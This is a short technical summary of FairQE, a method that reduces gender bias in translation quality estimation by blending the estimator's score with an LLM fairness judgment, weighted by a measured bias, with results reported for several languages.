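*FairQE* tries to correct the scores without retraining the estimator. An LLM finds the gender cues and writes versions of the translation in other genders, and the ordinary estimator scores them all. If the gender is open, the bias *b* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. If the source specifies the gender, *b* is the amount by which a wrong version beats a right one. A second score *q*_LLM, from an LLM told to judge gender fairly, then gets a weight *w* that grows with the bias:

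$$w = \frac{5b}{1 + 5b}, \qquad q_{\text{final}} = w\, q_{\text{LLM}} + (1 - w)\, q_{\text{original}}$$

If the masculine version scores 0.85 and the feminine 0.81, *b* is 0.04 and the LLM's judgment gets a weight of about one sixth. If the two versions score the same, the original score doesn't change.

With CometKiwi 22 as the estimator, the ratio of feminine to masculine scores in ambiguous Spanish sentences rose from 0.983 to 0.995, where 1 is equal treatment. For sentences with a clear gender, the correct version scored higher in 74.0% of Hindi pairs, up from 55.3%, and in 97.3% of Arabic pairs, up from 95.0%. Agreement with human ratings of general quality in German stayed competitive or improved. Neutral translations still scored slightly below gendered ones in German, Spanish and Italian. The method needs several LLM calls for each sentence that contains a gender cue, which is practical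 for evaluating a system but probably not for filtering millions of training pairs.
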